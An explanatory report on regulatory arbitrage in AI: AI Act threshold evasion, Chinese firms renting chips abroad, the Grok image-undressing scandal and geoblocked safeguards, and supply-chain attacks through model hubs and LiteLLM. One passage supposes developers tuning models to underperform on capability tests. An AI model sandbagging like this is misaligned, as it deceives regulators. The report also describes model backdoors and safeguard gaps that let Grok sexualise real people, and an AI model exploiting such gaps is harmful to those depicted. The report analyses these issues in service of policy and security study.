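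A developer could train a very large model and use it to train a smaller one that stays below the EU AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. Chrysler similarly designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were less strict for light trucks than for passenger cars. The European Commission can still designate the smaller model as posing systemic risk, so staying below the threshold does not guarantee that the developer will avoid the stricter rules.

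Firms further downstream could also avoid stricter rules. A firm that adapts a high-risk system could steer it with written prompts instead of retraining it, and argue that this was not a "substantial" modification. A developer could sell schools a general-purpose model instead of a product designed for education, because the education product might be classed as high-risk.

One of the paper's examples fits badly because it may well describe illegal evasion. The paper suggests that developers might tune a model to do worse on tests of its capabilities, and compares this to the "defeat devices" that reduced emissions from Volkswagen's cars during testing. Those devices were illegal, and deceiving a regulator about what a model can do might well be illegal too.

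### Few documented cases

Yew and colleagues present all these moves as hypotheses. In 2025 they found little documentation of firms using them to avoid the AI Act, and they relied on precedents from other industries and often other countries. Some of these earlier attempts failed. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case because the photographs came from Illinois residents.

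There seems to have been no well-documented case since then of a company escaping the AI Act in one of these ways. The closest example in the paper is that developers also offer general-purpose products to schools. But these models are useful in schools, so offering them there is little evidence of the developers' motives.

The lack of cases isn't reassuring yet, because the high-risk rules haven't started and firms have had little to escape. Arbitrage is also hard to see from outside, since a developer that keeps a model just below a threshold has no reason to explain why. Researchers could look for an unusual number of models trained with just under 10^25 operations, as economists look for incomes that bunch just below a tax threshold, but they would need better figures on training compute than most developers publish.

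### Renting chips abroad

The clearest recent case of relocation involves US export controls. Since October 2022 the US has restricted Chinese companies' access to the advanced chips that developers use to train AI models, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The controls mainly covered the movement of chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy them could still rent them in a Malaysian data centre and send its work there over the internet.

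This gap predated the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs them, published opinions on cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS's position was that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

An August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, reports that many Chinese companies trained their models in foreign data centres, because training needs the most computing power, and ran the finished models at home. This was mostly legal, but a company could face legal trouble if it was on a US sanctions list, hid its ownership behind a shell company or smuggled chips into China.

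Chinese firms dominate the market for rented computing in South-East Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Caijing reports that contracted data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. That figure includes non-Chinese customers, so it doesn't measure how much work Chinese companies moved there.

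Some Chinese companies may also have bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) traces this possibility to May 2025, when the US announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a planned worldwide licensing system for AI chips. A year later, BIS issued guidance that an existing licence requirement from 2023 covered these subsidiaries wherever they were (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). On that reading, a subsidiary that bought such chips without a licence broke the rules even before the guidance came out.

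The same question arises over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of breaking export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his claim that it "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The US bars the sale of the GB300 and other chips in its line to Chinese firms. According to Caijing, renting alone would usually have been legal, so whether Moonshot broke the rules depends largely on whether it acquired the servers or only used somebody else's. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

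US policy has changed direction. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The table lists the main changes.

| Date | Change in US rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tighter controls on advanced chips for China begin |
| November 2023 | Licence requirement for companies with headquarters in China |
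| May 2025 | Government announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China; House of Representatives passes a bill to control remote access |
| May 2026 | Guidance that the 2023 requirement covers subsidiaries abroad |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies |

In August, BIS was already examining how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). By 12 November, some of these companies were trying to secure more foreign capacity because they expected tighter rules (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). The new rule took effect a week later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

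Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes another exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

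These details could lead to more arbitrage. The limit applies to each data centre or group of data centres linked into one network, so a company might rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators to stay under it. That would be an awkward way to train a large model, and Garcia Herrero considers the limit low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. A company might also describe its work as a recommendation system, which the data centre's operator may find hard to check.

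Renting computing power abroad moved model training and avoided a licence requirement, but there is no evidence that it reduced anyone's safety work. Export controls don't require a developer to test its model or add safeguards, and a Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia and sells it in China must still follow Chinese rules on the finished product. The US government objects to the more capable Chinese models that result, which is more a national security concern than one about careless development. The practice is therefore good evidence that AI firms will move work across borders when a rule makes it worthwhile, but only weak evidence that there is a gap in safety rules for them to exploit.

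### Moving the company or the release

Threats to leave a country are easier to find than actual departures. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules there were too strict. OpenAI has stayed, and has since signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. The threat may have influenced lawmakers, but OpenAI did not escape any rules by moving.

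A developer could also train its model outside the EU and sell it inside. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but according to Yew and colleagues, it is an open question whether that law covers training done elsewhere. The developer would be free to use more data, but the move wouldn't directly affect safety testing. American and Chinese developers wouldn't need to move, since they already do most of their work outside the EU.

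There seems to be no documented case of a developer moving a model's release from one country to another to escape a safety rule. Developers instead withhold products or features from countries whose rules they dislike. This changes who can use the product but doesn't move the company or its work.

### Choosing between national test schemes in the EU

Firms could also look for the most lenient regulator within the EU. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act gave each member state until August 2026 to set up a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which firms develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. Ahern (2025) predicts in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that firms will practise "sandbox arbitrage", choosing the scheme that seems least strict.

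Countries were preparing at different speeds. In June 2025, a year before the deadline, only Spain had a scheme running, which had received 44 applications and accepted 12. Five other countries were actively preparing one, four had announced their intentions, and sixteen had published no detailed plans. Some countries will have caught up since.

It is less clear what a firm would gain from a lenient sandbox. Sandboxes generally can't relax the law, and taking part doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but people it harms during testing can still sue. The main attraction would probably be a favourable reading of a vague rule, such as whether a system counts as high-risk. Participation is meant to have the same legal effects across the EU, which should help honest firms but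 could also spread the effect of one regulator's lenient reading to other countries.

Ahern relies on reasoning and experience with financial technology and data protection, and gives no example of a firm choosing an AI sandbox because it was lax. A firm might equally choose a country because its regulator answers questions quickly and provides a single point of contact. So far there is no evidence that applications have moved because a sandbox was lax, or that safety has suffered. The delay to the high-risk rules also gives firms less reason to seek a sandbox soon.

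### Do governments race to the bottom?

If firms can move, governments may weaken their rules to attract or keep them. Suppose two countries each have an AI industry worth 10 a year, and strict rules would prevent harm worth 3 in each country that adopts them. If only one country adopts strict rules, a share *m* of its industry moves to the other.

- A country that relaxes its rules alone gains 10*m* in business and suffers harm of 3, so relaxing pays if *m* is above 30%.
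- A country whose rival has already relaxed keeps 10 − 10*m* if it stays strict and 7 if it relaxes too, so relaxing again pays if *m* is above 30%.

Above that level, both countries relax their rules, no industry moves, and each country ends up with 7 instead of 10. Below it, both do better by staying strict. So the argument depends heavily on how much activity actually moves.

The best evidence from older fields is about pollution. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which Abiri cites, concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology. This suggests that *m* is low for factories. It may be higher for AI, because a company can rent a data centre in another country much faster than it can build a steel plant there. The review also studied competitiveness itself, not whether governments weakened their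 rules for fear of losing it.

Finance may be a closer comparison, since money crosses borders almost as easily as data. Ahern cites research that links the opening of a regulatory sandbox for financial technology to more venture capital investment in the field, so investors may respond to friendlier regulators. But a sandbox can be helpful without being lax, and these findings don't show that banks moved to avoid stricter safety rules or that countries then competed to weaken them.

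AI adds a motive that the toy example leaves out. Governments may relax their rules because they fear that a rival country will get ahead, even if no company would leave. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three mistaken assumptions:

- that a technological lead lasts
- that regulation slows innovation a lot
- that moving faster with fewer rules makes a country safer

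He counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If every country follows the same reasoning, each gives up its safeguards and none gains a lasting advantage.

This is a strong argument against giving up permanent rules for a short lead. But fast diffusion also weakens the case for one country regulating alone. If a rival can soon build a similar model, a country's own rules protect it less from what that model can do, and its government may conclude that strict rules are pointless. Abiri's evidence that regulation costs little comes largely from environmental policy, as he acknowledges, so it doesn't establish how much a particular AI rule would slow a developer.

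Competition clearly affects the debate over AI rules, but governments have not weakened them everywhere. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters warned was needed because America might otherwise lose to China. The measure did not become law, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, though its lawmakers gave delays in technical standards as a reason.

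### Rules that follow the product

Relocation achieves little if a law applies to everyone who sells in a market, as the AI Act does. The small firm could move its headquarters and computers to Nairobi, but it would still have to comply if it sold the chatbot to French hospitals. The November 2026 chip rule depends instead on the nationality of the customer's parent company, which is also harder to change than the location of a data centre.

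In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (October 2026), Okoro and Radeljić examine how far the EU's rules reach by working through the same business scenarios for South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. In one scenario, an African company that supplies credit scores to a bank in the EU would probably be the provider of a high-risk system, with the full set of duties. If it supplied fraud detection instead, the system would not automatically be high-risk, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its rule on credit scoring.

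The Act can also reach companies through contracts. A firm in Kenya that labels data for a European developer doesn't become a provider, but its customer may demand testing records, the right to inspect its work and notice of any changes. Okoro and Radeljić expect that these demands may go further than the law. For the labelling contractor behind the hospital's chatbot, a customer's questionnaire could therefore matter more than the text of the Act. This would narrow the gap between the contractor and the developer, provided the customer checks the answers.

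The study is also relevant to the nurse's case, because it argues that human review does not necessarily take a system outside the Act. People may still be using the system's output if it informs the reviewer's decision. But the Act has no detailed test for when people "use" an output in the EU, and the study found little official guidance on outputs that pass through human reviewers. A firm that tried this arrangement would therefore have room to argue in court that the Act does not apply.

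All of this shows how the law could reach companies abroad, but not whether it has changed what they do. Okoro and Radeljić worked from public documents and hypothetical scenarios, without interviews, confidential contracts or companies' internal records. They warn that public sources may give too much weight to large firms and that four countries can't represent Africa. Their timetable, which has most high-risk rules starting in August 2026, predates the EU's postponement. The credit-scoring company now has until December 2027 to comply.

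Market-access rules also apply only within the market. If a bank in Nairobi buys an AI system from a European supplier and uses it only on Kenyan customers, the bank generally falls outside the Act. Those customers' protection depends on Kenyan law, the bank's care, and whether the supplier sells the same product in Nairobi as in Paris.

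## One product with different safeguards in different countries

A supplier that sells in both Nairobi and Paris can build one product to the stricter standard, sell a different version in each city, or stay out of Paris. Companies that choose separate versions often use geoblocking, which switches off a product or feature for users in certain places. They estimate each user's location, for example from an internet address, and apply that country's settings.

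On the same day in January 2026, Grok's makers announced a worldwide safeguard and a local one for its image editor.

### Three million images in eleven days

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. People can use it through its own website and app or on Musk's social network, X. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X's users could use Grok to edit images posted there, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Users were soon using it to undress strangers, including children, in photographs. Around 9 January, the company limited image generation to paying users.

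The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 270,000 a day. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a narrower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. The daily figures are fairly close, but neither shows how many of the images were illegal. A sexualised picture of an adult in a bikini can be lawful, and its legality may vary by country.

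Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok. The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California announced its own two days later. Malaysia and the Philippines later restored access after xAI said it had added safety measures (The Express Tribune, 2026).

### A worldwide block and a local one

On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people to put them in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothing. This applied to all users, including paying ones. X also said it would geoblock the generation of images of people in such clothing wherever that was illegal. It did not name the countries, according to DW, so outsiders could not check whether it had chosen the right ones.

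*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a post in which Musk explained the difference. With adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. Musk called this the de facto standard in America and said it would vary elsewhere with local law. Protection for real people was therefore meant to be the same everywhere, and only the rules for imaginary people depended on the user's country.

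### What still worked

The Associated Press tested Grok the next morning. Kurtenbach (2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*) reports that free users could still edit images through a button on X and on the separate Grok website and app, which contradicted the company's statement that only paying subscribers could do so. A free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis, but this is little evidence about the geoblock because such images are often legal there.

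A day later, *The Guardian* turned photographs of fully clothed, real women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. It could post the results on X without any sign of moderation. The 14 January announcement had covered the Grok account on X, only one of several ways to reach the tool.

The company's lawyers later said that stricter limits on images of real people had applied worldwide since at least 20 January, on X and on Grok's website. The Amsterdam court found it unclear why these limits apparently did not cover the standalone app. On 9 March the Dutch foundation Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. Reuters also found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal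 hate content* (2026).

These tests showed gaps in the worldwide safeguard. Nobody seems to have published a proper test of the local safeguard. That would require sending the same requests from strict and lax countries on the same day, through X, the website and the app. Ofcom announced an audit of Grok on X for February and March, using its own accounts and devices, but an audit in one country can't show how the safeguards differ between countries.

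### The user's country and the victim's country

A geoblock normally depends on where the user is, but the person who needs protection may live somewhere else. Suppose a man in a country with no relevant law finds a photograph of a Dublin woman on X, edits it and posts the result. A block on users in Ireland would not have stopped him, and her colleagues can see the edited image.

Rachel Morrogh, who runs the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, made this objection the day after X's announcement. In the Law Society Gazette's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026), she adds that users in strict countries could easily bypass the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

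This objection is serious because the worldwide block let some images of real people through. If the block had worked, it would have protected real people from users in every country, and the geoblock would have affected only images of imaginary adults.

The Amsterdam court based its order of 26 March on where the victim lives. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the court banned the use of Grok to undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also banned the making and distribution of child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands, and barred X from offering Grok while it could still produce illegal images. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

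Offlimits (2026), which brought the case, argues that the ban works worldwide because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. DutchNews.nl (2026) reads it more narrowly, as covering only images of Dutch residents that have spread in the Netherlands. Offlimits seems right about the practical effect, because a photograph doesn't show where someone lives, and the only sure way to avoid undressing Dutch residents is to undress nobody. But the order doesn't protect a woman in Brazil, and the daily penalty reaches its limit after 100 days. A rich company could decide to pay it, although keeping Grok on X would still break the order.

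### Slow regulators and changing laws

The Dutch court issued a binding order about three months after the image editor launched. Regulators have taken longer. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission disagrees, platforms could leave a risky tool out of their assessments by treating it as somebody else's product.

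In Britain, Ofcom decided in February that its powers cover X but not xAI (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content. It had made no provisional finding against X. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

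In July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to order the developer itself, xAI, to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The company denies liability, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

In the US, the rules differ by state and have changed quickly. On 1 August, Minnesota banned websites and software that let users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts that the original photo doesn't show. The law allows fines of up to $500,000 for companies. xAI sued on free speech grounds and lost its first attempt to block the law (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). An appeals court suspended the law on 2 October, according to News.at's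 *US-Gericht stoppt KI-Nacktbild-Verbot nach Klage von Musks* (2026). A company that matched its safeguards to Minnesota law would have had to change them twice in about two months.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under existing consumer protection laws. They allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The companies reply that users deliberately got around the protections. Popular AI notes that neither court has ruled on the allegations.

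The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people without consent took effect on 2 December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or better enforcement of the rules it had. The Dutch case partly supports her, since the court relied on existing privacy and criminal law. But a specific ban is easier to apply, and it covers the AI system as well as the platform that spreads the images.

### Products that companies kept out of the EU

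Some companies have avoided EU rules by withholding or delaying products in the EU. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) links Meta's refusal to a policy environment shaped by the AI Act. Privacy law seems a better explanation for the 2024 decision. A month earlier, at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, Meta had paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. When Meta made the decision, the AI Act was not yet in force, and its duties for general-purpose models were a year away.

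Meta's other releases also suggest that the AI Act was not the reason it withheld its multimodal models from the EU. In the same month, it released Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model, in the EU. That model took more than 10^25 operations to train, which puts it above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The multimodal models that Meta withheld that September were much smaller. If Meta had been acting out of fear of the Act, it would have had more reason to withhold the large text model.

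Meta's plan to offer the multimodal models in the UK fits this explanation less well. Data protection law there is almost the same as in the EU, but the AI Act does not apply. Meta said it saw less regulatory uncertainty in the UK. That is plausible, because regulators can enforce similar laws differently, but a company that wanted to put pressure on the EU would also say this.

Apple attributed another delay to competition law. In June 2024 it said that Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, would not reach EU users that year because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. The features arrived on European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. European Mac users could already use them in American English. The AI Act and privacy law cover both Macs and iPhones, but the EU had applied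 the Digital Markets Act's duties to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's. This supports Apple's statement that the Digital Markets Act was the relevant law, but not its claim that the law made a delay necessary.

Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its launch in most of the world. Ireland's data protection regulator had complained that Google had not shown it an assessment of the privacy risks. Google gave users more information and more control over their data at the EU launch, so the delay probably improved the product's safeguards a little.

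All three decisions predate the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. They show that companies will withhold AI products because of European law, but not how companies respond to the AI Act now that these duties apply.

### When the strictest rule spreads

Companies can also find it easier to follow EU rules everywhere, which spreads those rules beyond Europe. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this in 2012. Bradford argued that it requires a large market, regulators able to enforce strict rules, and customers who can't simply move away. Making a separate product for the strict market must also be difficult or expensive. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the planned AI Act would have this effect.

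A simple calculation shows how these conditions work together. Suppose a product earns a profit of *M* in a strict market before the cost of complying there, *C*. Using the same safeguards elsewhere would lose the company *L*, for instance because some customers want fewer restrictions. Building and maintaining a separate version would cost *S*. The company would also expect to pay *E* in penalties, because it sometimes gives people the wrong version. Its options then cost:

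- one strict version everywhere: *C* + *L*
- separate versions: *C* + *S* + *E*
- leaving the strict market: *M*

The strict rule spreads if both *L* is less than *S* + *E* and *C* + *L* is less than *M*. The table uses invented numbers, with *C* at 4 and *L* at 6 throughout.

| Situation | One strict version | Separate versions | Leave | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to locate people (*S* = 1, *E* = 2, *M* = 30) | 10 | 7 | 30 | Separate versions |
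| Hard to locate people (*S* = 1, *E* = 8, *M* = 30) | 10 | 13 | 30 | One strict version |
| Second version needs its own training run (*S* = 10, *E* = 2, *M* = 30) | 10 | 16 | 30 | One strict version |
| Same, but the product earns little in the strict market (*S* = 10, *E* = 2, *M* = 5) | 10 | 16 | 5 | Leave |

#### Grok

X's announcements fit this calculation fairly well. To vary its safeguards for images of real people, X would need to know where the person in the photograph lives, which is much harder than locating the user. By refusing to undress anyone, the company would also presumably lose few customers it could openly defend keeping. A worldwide block was therefore cheaper. For imaginary adults, the user's location is often enough to tell which law applies, and looser rules may attract paying customers, so it made sense to vary the safeguards by country.

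This was probably not a Brussels effect, though. European regulators did put pressure on X, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*, but Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked Grok and California was investigating. The backlash might have led to a worldwide block without any EU rule.

The strict rule also spread further in announced policy than in practice. Penalties affect the calculation only if the company expects to pay them, and the Commission had not reached a decision more than ten months after opening its investigation. When *E* is that low, a company can announce a worldwide safeguard and do little to make it work.

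#### Meta

Meta's models resemble the last row of the table. Meta gave these models away, so withholding them from the EU cost it little direct revenue. For this decision, what the models earned in Europe mattered more than the size of the European market. Bradford's conditions might instead suggest that Meta would apply EU rules everywhere, because the EU has about 450 million people and training a separate model for Europe would have been very expensive.

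Meta treated its chatbot differently, launching a text-only version in the EU in March 2025 with fewer features than the American one. Meta AI is part of WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and helps keep users on services that earn a great deal from advertising. Leaving Europe without the chatbot for good would have cost Meta more, so it was worth making a separate version.

Locating users was also harder for the open-weight models. A company that runs its own chatbot can check each user's location, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. Meta therefore relied on its licence, which gave people living in the EU and companies based there no right to use the multimodal models, except as users of finished products. A company in Boston could therefore build a chatbot on the model and sell it to hospitals in Lyon, even though a Lyon company could not legally build the same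 product. French regulators would find the Boston company harder to inspect because it was outside the EU.

#### The bank in Nairobi

By the same calculation, improvements to training data and to the main safety tests would probably reach the bank in Nairobi as well, because developers usually make those choices and run those tests once for each model. The bank's supplier could more easily leave out safeguards added at the end of the supply chain, such as a notice that the customer is talking to a machine, detailed logs or a human reviewer. Strict rules on developers are therefore more likely to help people in other countries than strict rules on deployers, unless the developer keeps its model out of the strict market.

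## How security flaws in shared models spread to the systems built on them

A security flaw in a shared model can spread to products built on it in every country, just as a safety improvement can. If someone uploads a tampered model to a hub such as Hugging Face, anyone who downloads it may bring the flaw into their own product.

Some types of model file can contain code that runs as soon as a computer opens the file. This code could steal passwords without affecting the model's answers. A model can also have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

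### From a model hub to a hospital

Suppose the small firm that makes the hospital's chatbot wants nurses to call upset patients first. It finds a free model that sorts messages into positive, neutral and negative. The model then reaches the hospital in five steps:

1. A stranger uploads the model to a hub.
2. An engineer at the firm downloads it, often with a single line of code that names the model.
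3. The firm fine-tunes it on patients' messages and saves the result as a new model.
4. The firm packages the new model with its other software, often in a container image, which holds everything a program needs to run.
5. The hospital starts using the package.

Code hidden in the original file would run on the firm's computers when the engineer first opened it. The code might not spread further, because fine-tuning normally produces a new file, but a backdoor trained into the model could survive fine-tuning. If the package downloads the original model whenever it starts, the hospital's computers would open the flawed file too.

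### Flagged models in public code

Hugging Face works with security companies that scan its models and flag dangerous ones. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), published in October, examines how often programmers use flagged models anyway. It covers 16,977 models that the company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* counts more than 2.5 million public models on Hugging Face, so the flagged models in the study are under 1% of the total.

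The researchers searched for the models' exact names on GitHub, where programmers share code in project folders called repositories. They also used Hugging Face's records to find adapted versions and applications hosted on the site.

| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
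| Adapted versions | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Some of this use is harmless. The flagged model with the most references (976) is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing, and programmers mainly use it in automated tests.

Adapting a model seems to spread flaws less than reusing it directly. Of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent model, only 57 have a parent that is also flagged. Of the 419 adapted versions, 43 are flagged, though the scanner may not have checked them all.

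Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, to see how programs load these models. They replaced each flagged model's name with a marker and traced where the marker went in the program. They found 195 distinct patterns of use, none of which included a check on where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it. Some programs did check a condition before loading a model, but only to choose which model to use or to see whether they already had a copy.

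The researchers also compared each model's flaw with the way programs loaded the model, in the most relevant software frameworks. They found 554 places where a flaw could matter, and 553 lacked the right protection. In 272 of these, the program used a loading function with no safeguard against hidden code. In another 261, a safeguard existed, but the programmer had left it out or switched it off. The other 20 involved flaws that take effect when the model runs.

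The figure of 261 may overstate the danger because PyTorch, a widely used framework, made safer loading its default in 2025. Some programs that leave out the setting may therefore be safe with a recent version.

### A flagged model with 655,000 downloads

The study's main example is a small model that classifies the sentiment of text, much like the one in the hospital example. The scanner flagged it because its file could run hidden code, but it has more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appears 594 times in 449 repositories, including established projects such as the language-processing library Spark NLP. Five repositories distribute container images that include it, and 82 applications on Hugging Face use it.

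Other people have made 24 adapted versions, which have been downloaded 11,925 times in total. Only four use a safer file format designed not to carry code. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, and several of the scanned versions triggered warnings.

The hub's warning therefore appears on the model's page but isn't passed along with the model. An engineer who copies a line of code from another project may never visit that page. The hospital is even less likely to see the warning, because it may not know that its chatbot includes the model.

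### Flagged does not mean exploited

Nguyen and colleagues measured potential exposure and did not look for attacks. They searched code without running it, so some programs may never load the models named in their code. A flag also depends on the accuracy of an automated scanner.

Far fewer models seem to be deliberately malicious. A November scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads before Hugging Face disabled them (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). A copy of one was still available on another platform, Ollama. The scan could not count models already taken down, such as those in 13 malicious repositories that Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier, on the day they appeared (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The count of five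 isn't directly comparable with the 16,977 flagged models because the scanning methods differed.

The study probably undercounts in other ways. It covers only one hub and public code on GitHub, and most companies keep their product code private, so the small firm's chatbot would not appear in it. The search also misses programs that assemble a model's name while running, and the scanner does not detect poisoned training data, which someone has altered to make a model misbehave.

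### Two compromises of the same supplier

Attackers can also reach AI products through the software around a model. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs use AI services from many companies through one interface. In 2026, attackers twice got malicious code into its releases.

The March attack began when a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised another supplier's product, Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's release system installed automatically (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). Two malicious versions of LiteLLM followed, which collected passwords and access keys. They were online for less than an hour, but Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

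One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. There were also unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed AI companies' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*). The disruption to Meta thus began with a weakness at the maker of a security scanner and spread through two other suppliers.

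It is unclear how many organisations the attack harmed. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that it affected more than 2,500 organisations and 430,000 automated systems for building software. CloudSEK says it reconstructed these figures from estimated exposure and that they need independent checking. The number of systems is about nine times the number of downloads, so it probably includes many that never ran the malicious code.

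After an attack in March, LiteLLM (2026) rebuilt its release process, partly to prevent tampering. Attackers succeeded again in October, using a key the company had accidentally published in May. Staff had removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key itself. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports roughly 49,000 downloads in about two hours. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals often use such credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

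### Would uniform laws have helped?

LiteLLM, Mercor and Meta are all American companies, so identical laws in every country would have helped only if those laws had required someone to check for malicious code. There is no evidence that LiteLLM was careless because its legal duties were light. Its staff had already decided that the published key needed cancelling, but failed to cancel it.

It is harder to tell whether regulation affects the use of flagged models, because Nguyen and colleagues did not compare countries or industries. Researchers could test whether programmers in strictly regulated fields, such as banking, use fewer flagged models than other programmers, but they would probably need access to private code.

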